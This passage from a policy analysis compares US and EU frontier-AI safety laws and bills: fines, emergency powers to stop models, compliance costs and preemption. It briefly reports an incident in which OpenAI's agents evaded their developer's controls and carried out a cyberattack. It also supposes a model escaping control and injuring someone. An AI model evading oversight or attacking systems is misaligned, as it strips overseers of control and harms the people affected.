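The FRONTIER Act lets each verifier choose its methods, but its condition for licensing verifiers may be stricter than current science can meet. An applicant's plan must be "adequate to ensure" the required level of safety, and for loss of control, nobody could find that with confidence today. An honest official might therefore reject every applicant. The duty to hire a verifier begins only after the first licence is granted, so no developer would then face an adequacy assessment. A less demanding official could license verifiers with weak methods, which would give guesswork official approval.

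Congress could avoid this by licensing verifiers for particular subjects, starting with security and filters and leaving loss of control until later. Compliance audits can begin before any verifiers are licensed, because an auditor can learn a good deal from records and interviews. Under the bill, existing large developers would have to hire their first compliance auditor within a year of enactment, whether or not the Under Secretary had licensed any verifiers.

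## Penalties and government powers to stop a model

An auditor or verifier may find that a developer has broken its safety framework, but cannot punish the company or take its model off the market. In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general can sue for a fine. The main federal proposals would also let the government stop a dangerous model, though they differ on who would decide and how dangerous the model would have to be.

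### Which failures lead to a fine

California's Attorney General can seek a fine from a large developer that doesn't publish a framework, breaks its own framework, fails to report a serious incident or makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A weak framework is not itself grounds for a fine. Larkfield, the invented developer, would risk a fine for running fewer than the 300 filter tests it promised, but not for setting a reckless threshold and keeping to it.

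The FRONTIER Act, in the text the U.S. House of Representatives received in July, would punish most of the same failures, but its rule on false statements is narrower. It would forbid a developer from knowingly giving false information in a transparency report, while California's rule also covers statements made elsewhere. If Larkfield told a journalist that outside testers had never got past its filters, knowing that they had, it would break California's rule but not the federal one, although older consumer protection laws might still apply.

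A company could face a federal fine if its plan fell short of minimum requirements that the Under Secretary of Commerce would write. The EU is stricter. The AI Act itself requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so a company that follows a poor plan exactly can still break the Act.

### The size of the fines

By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, according to Reuters, or roughly $124,000 a minute. The table shows how long a company with that revenue takes to bring in the maximum fine under each law or bill.

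| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Time to earn it at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act; Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes; 24 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million per violation per day | 8 minutes for each day of the violation |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 81 minutes for each day of the violation |
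| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

*A View from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observed that the June draft of the federal rules would vastly expand the states' penalty limits. It described the state figures as caps on total liability, but they apply to each violation, so a company that broke several promises could pay more. The total would depend on how a court counted the violations. For example, if Larkfield skipped ten tests before one release, a judge might count that as one violation or as ten.

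The FRONTIER Act settles part of that question by counting each day separately. A developer that went a whole year without publishing a framework could owe $365 million, which the $65 billion company earns in about two days. A large developer that runs a frontier model without registering faces a much smaller fine of $10,000 a day, which the same company earns in about five seconds.

Whether such fines deter a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rules. Suppose the $65 billion company needs another week to finish testing its filters, and expects the new model to bring in 5 per cent of its revenue. If it never recovers the lost sales, waiting costs it about $62 million. A $1 million fine would not change its decision even if it were certain to pay. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.95 billion, so the company would do better to wait if it thought the chance of paying that much was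 more than about 3 per cent.

Flat fines also take the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies. A laboratory that had revenue of $20 million a year and spent heavily on AI could be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, and a fine of $1 million a day would be 18 times its daily revenue. A fine set as a percentage of revenue adjusts for company size, and the EU's alternative limit of €15 million allows a meaningful fine against a company with few sales. Congress could copy both parts of the EU's formula.

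Companies have more to fear from other remedies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, and a judge might order Larkfield to finish its 300 tests and suspend sales in the meantime. The judge would rely on the plan to decide what to order, and a promise of "appropriate safeguards" would give her very little to enforce. In her review of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan argues that liability for severe harms is what would give a developer's other duties consequences, but the blueprint states it as a single principle and leaves the workable standard to be written later.

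### The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June

The federal government has already forced a developer to withdraw frontier models, without any of the powers now before Congress. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's access controls could not restrict Fable 5 to US citizens, so the company switched off both models for everyone. The government had not previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Earlier controls mostly covered chips and computing power.

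The legal forum Just Security noted that the government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to get past the models' safety controls, and that these weaknesses were minor and also found in other companies' models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that the letter relied on the export regulations and on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither depends on whether a developer has a safety framework or follows it.

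Anthropic worked with officials instead of going to court. The officials allowed a limited group of vetted users to access Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored global access the next day. In the meantime, according to Duncan (2026), members of Congress from both parties had demanded to know why the administration had acted and whether other AI companies should expect the same.

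The administration had also banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and the company was still fighting that decision in court. Because the government published no reasons for the June order, outsiders couldn't rule out a political motive, though the ban doesn't show there was one. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order a "standardless export letter". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private company's model. It recommended quick executive measures followed by legislation, because a later administration can easily undo executive action.

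The four proposals below would each create such a process. The table lists them from the weakest power to the strongest.

| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds for stopping a model | Role of the developer's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AEGIS draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Evidence |
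| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Evidence |
| SAFE AI draft | Secretary of Commerce | Model fails government safety standards | A way to show that the model meets them |
| MONITOR Act | A public authority | No approval yet | A possible condition of approval |

### A court order under Anthropic's AEGIS draft

AEGIS would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before it could stop a model. According to Channel NewsAsia, the department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An outside evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. No other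 federal agency could suspend a model.

A developer would have to publish a safety plan. Breaking the plan would not be a ground for suspension, but the plan could be used as evidence. Larkfield could show the judge that 300 attacks on the filters failed in testing, and the department could reply that real attackers have more time than the testers did.

Anthropic's critics have focused on how dangerous a model must be before the draft would let the government block it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* cites reporters who noted that the thresholds are high and that a company the bill would regulate wrote them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft also seems narrower than what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for in June.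 In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that government should be able to block models that outside assessment found to present "unacceptable risks". He published it days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

Anthropic calls its proposals "sensible" and says they would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models. The casualty and damage figures resemble those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, so developers already have to plan for harm on roughly that scale. A high threshold also protects customers who depend on a model and makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. Amodei had asked in his essay for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the June shutdown gave the company a practical reason to want them.

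Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* points out that none of the recent incidents caused harm on the scale of the trigger. The power could still be useful, because the judge would consider what a model might do next, not just what it had already done. But the Hugging Face breach shows how difficult the department's task could be. OpenAI's agents evaded the company's controls and carried out a cyberattack, both of which are on the draft's list. To stop the model, the department would still have had to show that an attack causing over $1 billion more damage was imminent.

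The word "imminent" is therefore a bigger obstacle than the figures. A model that could help someone start a pandemic easily passes the casualty test, but the department might not know of anyone who was about to try. The list of causes is also weak, since the published accounts do not include chemical or nuclear weapons. Congress could keep Anthropic's figures and its independent judge, add the missing weapons, and require a serious risk instead of an imminent one.

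### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Court review would come after the Secretary acted.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Larkfield on 1 April. He must normally first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but he can skip both if he explains in writing why there was no time. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. Larkfield has ten days to ask for a hearing. If it asks on 11 April, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 11 May, and he has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. If he then makes a full written finding, he can issue a final order lasting up to 90 days, which would be until 9 August if he issued it on 11 May. He can renew it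 for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point. The bill does not limit the number of renewals.

Every order must state what would end it and, if Larkfield could remove the danger, how it could do so. The company can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. An order can be partial, so the Secretary could forbid sales to anonymous users but let hospitals keep the model.

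The order would normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so Larkfield could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. But the order would bind only the company, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. If Larkfield had published the weights, independent users could keep running their copies.

A fine of $10 million a day might not stop a company that earns $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day, from defying an order. The threat of prison probably would, because anyone who wilfully broke an order, or told others to, could serve up to ten years.

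As in the AEGIS draft, the plan would mainly serve as evidence. The Secretary might conclude from Larkfield's test results that the danger was small, or from its broken promises that it was not. But the company could follow its framework perfectly and still receive an order, because an order depends on the danger. If the Secretary has published methods for measuring that danger, he must apply them before making a full finding, even if Larkfield's plan uses different ones.

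The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the harm need not be near. Almost any model with a dangerous capability might meet that definition, so the Secretary could use the power much more often than the word "emergency" implies. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but Congress should specify whether the harm must be near.

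Two of the bill's safeguards would have changed the events of June by requiring the Secretary to give Anthropic at least a preliminary basis for the order and to send Congress a copy within three days. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

That rule has a large gap, because whether it applies depends on the official's reason. An administration could avoid the procedure by citing a foreign policy concern, or a danger that it did not call imminent or catastrophic. It would then face fewer safeguards when stopping a less dangerous model than when stopping a more dangerous one. An export control letter like the one to Anthropic might still be lawful, depending on the reasons behind it.

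Larkfield also could not get a court to review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had issued a final one. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar episode under the FRONTIER Act could end before any court had reviewed it. The Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order either, so if he let it expire, the public might never learn his reasons. A court could overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

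The Secretary needs to be able to act quickly, because a cyberattack can spread in hours and a judge may take days to understand a new model. But he does not need 45 days without review, especially since he also chooses the hearing officer. Congress could let him stop a model on his own authority for ten days and then require a judge's approval to keep it stopped. This would combine the speed of the FRONTIER Act with the independence of Anthropic's draft.

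None of the changes reported in Representative Trahan's revision of the bill concerns fines or emergency orders.

### Blocking a release under the SAFE AI draft

Under the SAFE AI draft, the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that failed government safety standards without having to show that a disaster was near. Suppose a standard required developers to be confident that a model would succeed in fewer than 10 per cent of attacks on well-defended networks. Larkfield's model succeeded in 9 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 13 per cent. The Secretary could block the release on that result, while an emergency order would need evidence of what attackers might do with the model.

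This power would give the plan a clearer purpose. Representative Maloy said that developers ought to be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs). Larkfield could use its plan and test records to show this, but the government would set the standard. A developer that had tested carefully could meet it sooner than one that had to start again when the government asked for evidence.

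The sponsors also promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That authority would cover cases the standards missed, such as a capability that appeared after release.

The EU already has a comparable power. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the European Commission can require a company to add safeguards, and it can restrict a model's sale or have the company withdraw it. A company that refuses risks the 3 per cent fine.

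Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The government has a reasonable case for some delay, since it would have to write the standards, consult on them and recruit evaluators, and companies would need time to comply. A rushed standard could also block useful models for poor reasons.

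But frontier models can advance a lot in 18 months. OpenAI first classed a model as "High" risk for cybersecurity in February 2026, and by August, six months later, it thought another might have reached "Critical", the next level. Hashim, who called the delay the draft's biggest problem, is right that it could leave the public unprotected against models much more capable than those the drafters had in mind.

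An emergency power requires an official, a procedure and a court, but it can start before the standards are finished. The FRONTIER Act sets no waiting period for its emergency orders, although it gives the Under Secretary up to 180 days to write the licensing rules. The SAFE AI sponsors could likewise start their emergency power on the day the law passes, publish interim rules on security within six months, and leave harder subjects such as loss of control until later.

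### Approval before release under the MONITOR Act

Under the powers described so far, a developer may release a model unless the government steps in. The MONITOR Act would instead keep a model off the market until a public authority approved it. Senator Schiff introduced the Act on 3 December, according to a news release that Targeted News Service carried.

Schiff had explained in October why he would not leave the decision to companies. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him as blaming "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, in which a company that takes more care falls behind its rivals. Licensing would deal with both, because no company could gain by skipping a safety test that every company had to pass before selling a model. The public would also not have to rely on an official noticing the danger in time.

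The main drawback of licensing is delay, because a model stays off the market until the authority acts. Suppose five developers each submit four new versions a year, and each review takes a team 30 days. That is 600 days of work a year, so one team would fall further behind every month and two would have little time to spare. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if the reviewers missed their deadline, but under licensing the developer would have to wait. Congress would need to fund the authority for its busiest months and give it a deadline, with a limited extension when a review raised serious questions.

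Licensing would also give officials more opportunity for political favouritism, since they would decide on every release. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, made a similar objection to Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, which would require government testing before release. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes him as calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill would also let the Energy Department demand a model's weights, code and training data. It would fine developers $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying, which a large developer could pay with a small share of its sales. A licensing law needs much larger penalties, or an injunction, to work.

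Even without a licensing law, developers may not be free to release models as they choose. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that licensing already exists in practice, although an executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory scheme. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly but began with a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would protect companies more than such informal requests do, even if it made approval compulsory.

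Requiring approval before release would not, by itself, have covered the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had not released the model. In September, Schiff praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). These monitors could help earlier, by objecting to an unsafe test environment before anyone ran the model in it.

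The effect of licensing on planning would depend on what the authority examined. If it relied only on its own tests, Larkfield's plan would hardly matter. If Larkfield also had to submit a convincing plan, it would have a strong reason to write a precise one, because an official could refuse the licence until the company explained what it meant by "appropriate safeguards". Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising as little as possible.

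## What planning costs and how overlapping laws add to it

Writing a safety framework is cheap for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Testing a model, protecting it from theft and delaying its release can cost far more. But the leading developers did some of this before any law required a plan, and a planning law costs a developer only the extra spending it causes.

### Which costs the law adds

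The twelve companies that published frameworks voluntarily had already paid for most of the writing. For them, a law mainly adds the cost of lawyers' time to check that the text covers every compulsory topic, review it each year and justify any important change. A new developer also has to pay for writing the whole document.

Developers also test their models because customers want to know what the models can do. Larkfield, the invented developer, would probably not build ten copies of a power company's network for that purpose. California's SB 53 doesn't require it to, because the law lets each developer choose its own tests. The EU's Code of Practice adds more to developers' costs because signatories must analyse a fixed set of risks.

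Safeguards can be the most expensive item, but the law accounts for only part of their cost. OpenAI spent heavily on moving training jobs to more secure systems after the Hugging Face breach, mostly because its own security had failed. Developers also have a commercial reason to prevent theft, because a rival with the stolen weights could sell the same model. Filters against biological misuse bring in little revenue, so developers are more likely to add them because of a law.

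Outside audits are the clearest added cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outsiders had done little to assess whether developers complied with their frameworks, and that no standard audit existed. An Illinois audit that took ten people three months at $400 an hour each would cost about $2 million.

Delay could cost more than everything else on this list. In the earlier example of a company with $65 billion in revenue, a one-week delay cost about $62 million. SB 53 sets no waiting period, though. A developer in California has to delay a model only if its own framework requires it, or if the developer hasn't finished the transparency report.

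Publishing a plan also gives rivals some information about how a company tests and protects its models. The company can redact trade secrets, so the main added burden is deciding what to remove and explaining why.

The cost of legal exposure is harder to estimate. Older consumer protection laws already penalized misleading claims about safety, and California has used one of them against OpenAI. But before SB 53, a cautious company could avoid that risk by making no promises. Now it has to publish a plan, and the state can sue if the company breaks a promise in that plan.

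### What the published estimates cover

California's legislative analysts estimated SB 53's cost to the state, but not to developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) relied on the Department of Justice's forecast of about $1.1 million in the first financial year and $2 million a year after that, to pay for eight staff and outside consultants. The department said it could not carry out the bill without new funding. The committee also estimated that court time would cost about $1,000 an hour, but it could not predict how many cases there would be.

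Those figures are for a version of the bill that never became law. Under the July 2025 text, the department would have received incident reports from developers and summaries of mandatory audits. Legislators then removed the audits and sent the incident reports to Cal OES. In September the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the department's figures and gave none for Cal OES. Both analyses also include $2.5 million to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that is a separate project under SB 53.

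If a developer employed 20 people full time on its framework and reports, at $500,000 each (both figures are illustrative), the team would cost $10 million a year. That would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold, and about 0.015 per cent for one with revenue of $65 billion.

The share would be much higher for the young laboratory that the FRONTIER Act would cover but California's law does not. That laboratory earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years. The same team would cost it $30 million over that period, which is half its revenue but only 1.5 per cent of its spending. Its investors could afford the team, but the expense would be noticeable.

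If 15 of the 20 people would have done the same work without a law, the law adds the cost of the other five, which is $2.5 million a year. Legislators need to know what share of the work is due to the law, but this is hard to find out because companies have reasons to misstate it. A company that opposes the law has a reason to attribute the whole team to it, while one that wants credit for acting voluntarily has a reason to attribute nobody.

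The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

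CCIA's estimate is almost no help in working out what planning costs, because it measures gains to the federal budget rather than costs to developers. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, and CCIA counted 131 that states enacted in 2025. When CCIA published the estimate, California's was the only planning law that a governor had signed.

### Innovation, China and smaller developers

The main industry objection to SB 53 was that it would slow innovation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), critics argued that the evidence of danger was still too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle new work. The bill's sponsors replied, in a letter quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They also pointed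 out that it imposed no technical standards.

That reply answers the objection but weakens the case for the law. If every developer already does what SB 53 requires, the law can't slow them down or make them safer by much. Its burdens and benefits both come mainly from companies that would otherwise do less. xAI, for example, dropped the capability thresholds in its draft framework before any state required a framework. A company like that would have to spend more than Anthropic to comply, and changing its behaviour would do more for safety.

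The objection is stronger against licensing laws such as the MONITOR Act, because a developer that has finished all its safety work might still have to wait for an official's approval.

Some argue that American developers will lose their lead if they have to do work that Chinese developers don't. The Trump administration takes this argument seriously, and its March 2026 legislative framework opposed state laws that conflict with a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance", according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

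A delay matters more if it accumulates. Suppose Larkfield is six months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor, and its safety review delays each model's release by two weeks. If its researchers start on the next model during the review, customers get every model two weeks late and the lead stays at five and a half months. If the researchers have to wait for the review to finish, Larkfield loses another two weeks with each model, and the lead is gone after about 13 models. A rule that halts training might make the researchers wait, but a planning law like SB 53 is unlikely to.

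Supporters can also reply that the state laws cover foreign companies whose models are available to American users. This reply is stronger for Chinese firms that want American customers than for those that only publish a model's weights, because a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States. A better reply is that a good plan protects the lead. A competitor that steals Larkfield's weights catches up immediately, and every framework under SB 53 has to explain how the developer prevents such theft.

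The revenue tests mostly exempt small companies from these laws. But a small company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic transparency reports, so the sponsors' claim that the bill would impose "no burden on smaller companies" is not quite true of the final law.

Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers's example was online safety law, where some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Those requirements do conflict, but they affect thousands of ordinary websites, while the planning laws apply to a handful of developers.

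Developers that publish their weights have a more specific complaint, which is that they have fewer safeguards to put in a plan. Larkfield can filter requests and close the accounts of people who attack its filters. If it published the weights, users could remove the filters and run the model on their own computers, where Larkfield could not see them. An open-weight developer that plans honestly might therefore decide to keep its most dangerous models closed. This could hurt a company whose business depends on openness, and researchers who rely on free models. But the difficulty comes from the developer's choice to publish weights, which SB 53 does not forbid.

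The developers have been less hostile than their trade groups. The Senate's list of SB 53's opponents, dated 9 September 2025, includes CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. No frontier developer is on that list or on the list of supporters, although Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill that month. OpenAI and Anthropic have since drafted their own federal proposals, which include compulsory safety frameworks. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told a conference in September 2026 that large developers as well as safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

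### One developer under four laws

In 2028, when Illinois's planning duties begin, a developer that sells its models in America and Europe will have to comply with the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU at the same time. Suppose Larkfield is such a developer and has signed the EU's Code.

Much of the work overlaps. CSIS found four duties in every scheme it compared: having a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing a model's risks and reducing them. OpenAI already uses one document for both California and the EU. Larkfield could do the same, adding a chapter for each set of rules that requires more.

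| Duty | What Larkfield can share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | One core document | The EU adds harmful manipulation, a search for unlisted risks and reasons for the chosen risk limits |
| Report on a new model | Test results and descriptions of safeguards | Public report in California and New York; detailed report to the European AI Office |
| Incident report | Facts and timeline | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; 72 hours in New York; in the EU, a deadline that depends on severity |
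| Outside check | Logs and records | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois; outside evaluators under the EU Code, with exceptions; optional in California and New York |
| Internal use | Risk assessments | Regular summaries to Cal OES in California |
| Registration | Company details | Required by New York's DIGIT office |

Suppose Larkfield discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 3 April 2028 that one of its models has escaped its control and injured someone. The danger has passed, so California's 24-hour rule does not apply. If every deadline runs from the discovery, New York's report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday and California's by 18 April. Larkfield has to assemble the facts by Thursday for New York, and it can then send California much the same report, updated with whatever it has learned since. The California report therefore adds perhaps a few hours' work.

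Deciding whether an event counts as an incident under each law is harder than meeting different deadlines, because staff may have to apply several legal definitions while they are still trying to contain the model. A common definition would therefore save more effort than a common deadline.

Overlap also increases legal risk. If Larkfield breaks one promise in a shared framework, three states could each fine it, and the European AI Office could open its own inquiry. A company might therefore write a separate, narrower document for each government, though this would cost more and make its promises harder for the public to follow.

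In the earlier illustration, suppose the core work takes 20 people and each of the four sets of rules needs two more. Larkfield would employ 28 people at a cost of $14 million a year. A separate team of 20 for each set of rules would cost $40 million. If another 20 states passed their own versions and each needed two more people, the shared team would cost $34 million. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, but nearly 7 per cent for one at the $500 million threshold. The present overlap adds little cost because the laws are so similar, but the cost would rise quickly if states began to write different ones.

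More states may well pass laws. According to Lau and colleagues, the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, and many candidates had promised action on technology. The interest is bipartisan. In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require safety plans and incident reports.

### Attempts to override state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Congress can preempt state law by statute, but has so far refused to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

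President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws through an executive order instead of a statute. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones and made states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

The order did not repeal SB 53 or any other law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC made the same objection to the Federal Trade Commission's July 2026 proposal to treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as overridden wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

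Political pressure can stop a bill even when the legal argument is weak. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an earlier version of Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

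Representatives Obernolte and Trahan first proposed a broad preemption clause in Congress, then narrowed it. Their June discussion draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. It would have covered much more than safety plans, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the ban. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, among the critics of its preemption clause.

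The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to address catastrophic risk through transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce their general laws. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, this change from the June draft won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the earlier version.

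A summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, but the clause's wording is less clear. A state could argue that an obligation it imposed in 2025 is not "new" in 2027. The summary would be weak evidence against that argument, since judges start with the text of a statute. If Congress wants to displace the three laws, it should name them in the bill.

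ARI, the group that wants government to set safety standards, raised a more serious timing problem. The bill would override state laws at once, but the private market for verifying companies' safety work would take years to develop. If the bill passed in March 2027, large developers in California could also lose their state duty to have a framework that month, but those already in business would not have to publish a federal one until March 2028. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

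ARI also objected that the clause had no expiry date. The July bill would bind the states until Congress changed it. Fiefia had already complained about the June draft's three-year limit because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces the clause with "floor preemption". States could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, but the federal law would override weaker ones.

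### One national rule or a federal floor

The best argument for a single national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. A pandemic that began with help from Larkfield's model would reach Texas as easily as California, so it makes little sense for California's legislators to decide for Texans, who cannot vote for them, how careful Larkfield must be. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

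A single rule would also remove the repeated fines and definitions, and its enforcement would not have to depend on one administration. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. In a briefing on the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) described this as protection against the federal government becoming "a single point of failure".

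In a statement from his office, Congressman Jay Obernolte argues that one standard would prevent a patchwork of laws and give developers "clear rules of the road." The patchwork of planning laws is still small. Three similar state laws add little to the costs of a company that earns more than $500 million a year, and a federal law would not relieve Larkfield of its duties in Europe. Most of the expense of complying with many different laws would come from laws that states might pass next.

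Supporters of a federal floor doubt that Congress will keep a national law up to date. States passed every existing American planning law, and Illinois added a compulsory audit that California had considered and dropped. If Congress had made California's rules the uniform national standard in 2025, Illinois could not have required the audit. A floor would also protect the public if a later Congress or administration weakened the federal rules.

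Deciding which law is "more protective" is difficult in practice. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act would cover any theft of the weights. But SB 53 is stricter about false statements and requires a separate entry on internal use. A judge who compared the two laws as a whole could reasonably find either more protective. If she compared them clause by clause, only parts of SB 53 would survive, and developers would need lawyers to tell them which parts.

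Butler offered a simpler approach at the December debate, according to Keith. Congress would match the strongest state protections, and courts would set aside a state rule only if it directly conflicted with the federal one. This test is easy to apply to planning laws. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met a 15-day deadline, so the two rules do not conflict. But nearly every state law would remain in force, and Schruers's members would still face the differing rules they want to avoid.

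Congress could address much of that concern by standardising the paperwork. States could require stronger safeguards or additional tests, but they would have to accept the federal framework, incident form and audit report, and request only information those documents lacked. Larkfield would then maintain one set of documents with a few additions, and states could still act if the federal standard proved too weak.

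## What mandatory planning has achieved in other industries

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to show whether it prevents catastrophes. But for decades governments have required factories, food processors, oil companies and banks to write safety plans, and researchers have measured some of the results.

Scholars call this approach management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (*Management-Based Regulation*, 2003) distinguish it from other rules by the point at which the law intervenes. A technology rule requires a factory to install particular equipment, and a performance rule limits how much pollution it may emit. A management-based rule requires the factory to work out for itself where its pollution comes from and how to reduce it.

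### When compulsory planning suits a problem

Performance rules work well when the government can measure results cheaply, and technology rules work well when firms resemble each other and their methods change slowly. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for compulsory planning is strongest when neither condition is met. Contaminated meat is a good example because inspectors can't see bacteria, laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant, and no two plants work in quite the same way.

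The legislature must then decide whether to require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. In Coglianese and Lazer's model of the firm's decision, C is the cost of planning, M is the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, and E(M) is the gain it expects before planning. Without a legal requirement, a firm plans if E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive.

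Suppose a factory sees a 10 per cent chance that a study of its chemicals would reveal a change that cuts pollution and saves $1 million. The expected saving is $100,000, so the factory won't pay for a study that costs $150,000. A law that required only the study could reduce pollution, because a factory that found such a change would want to make it. Massachusetts took this approach in its Toxics Use Reduction Act, which requires firms to plan but not to follow their plans. In one survey, about 80 per cent of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

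More often, a safeguard benefits the public but loses money for the firm. Suppose a $50 million filter would save Larkfield, the invented AI developer, $10 million in losses. M is then minus $40 million, and Larkfield will install the filter only if it expects to lose more than a further $40 million by leaving it out. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small to change that decision.

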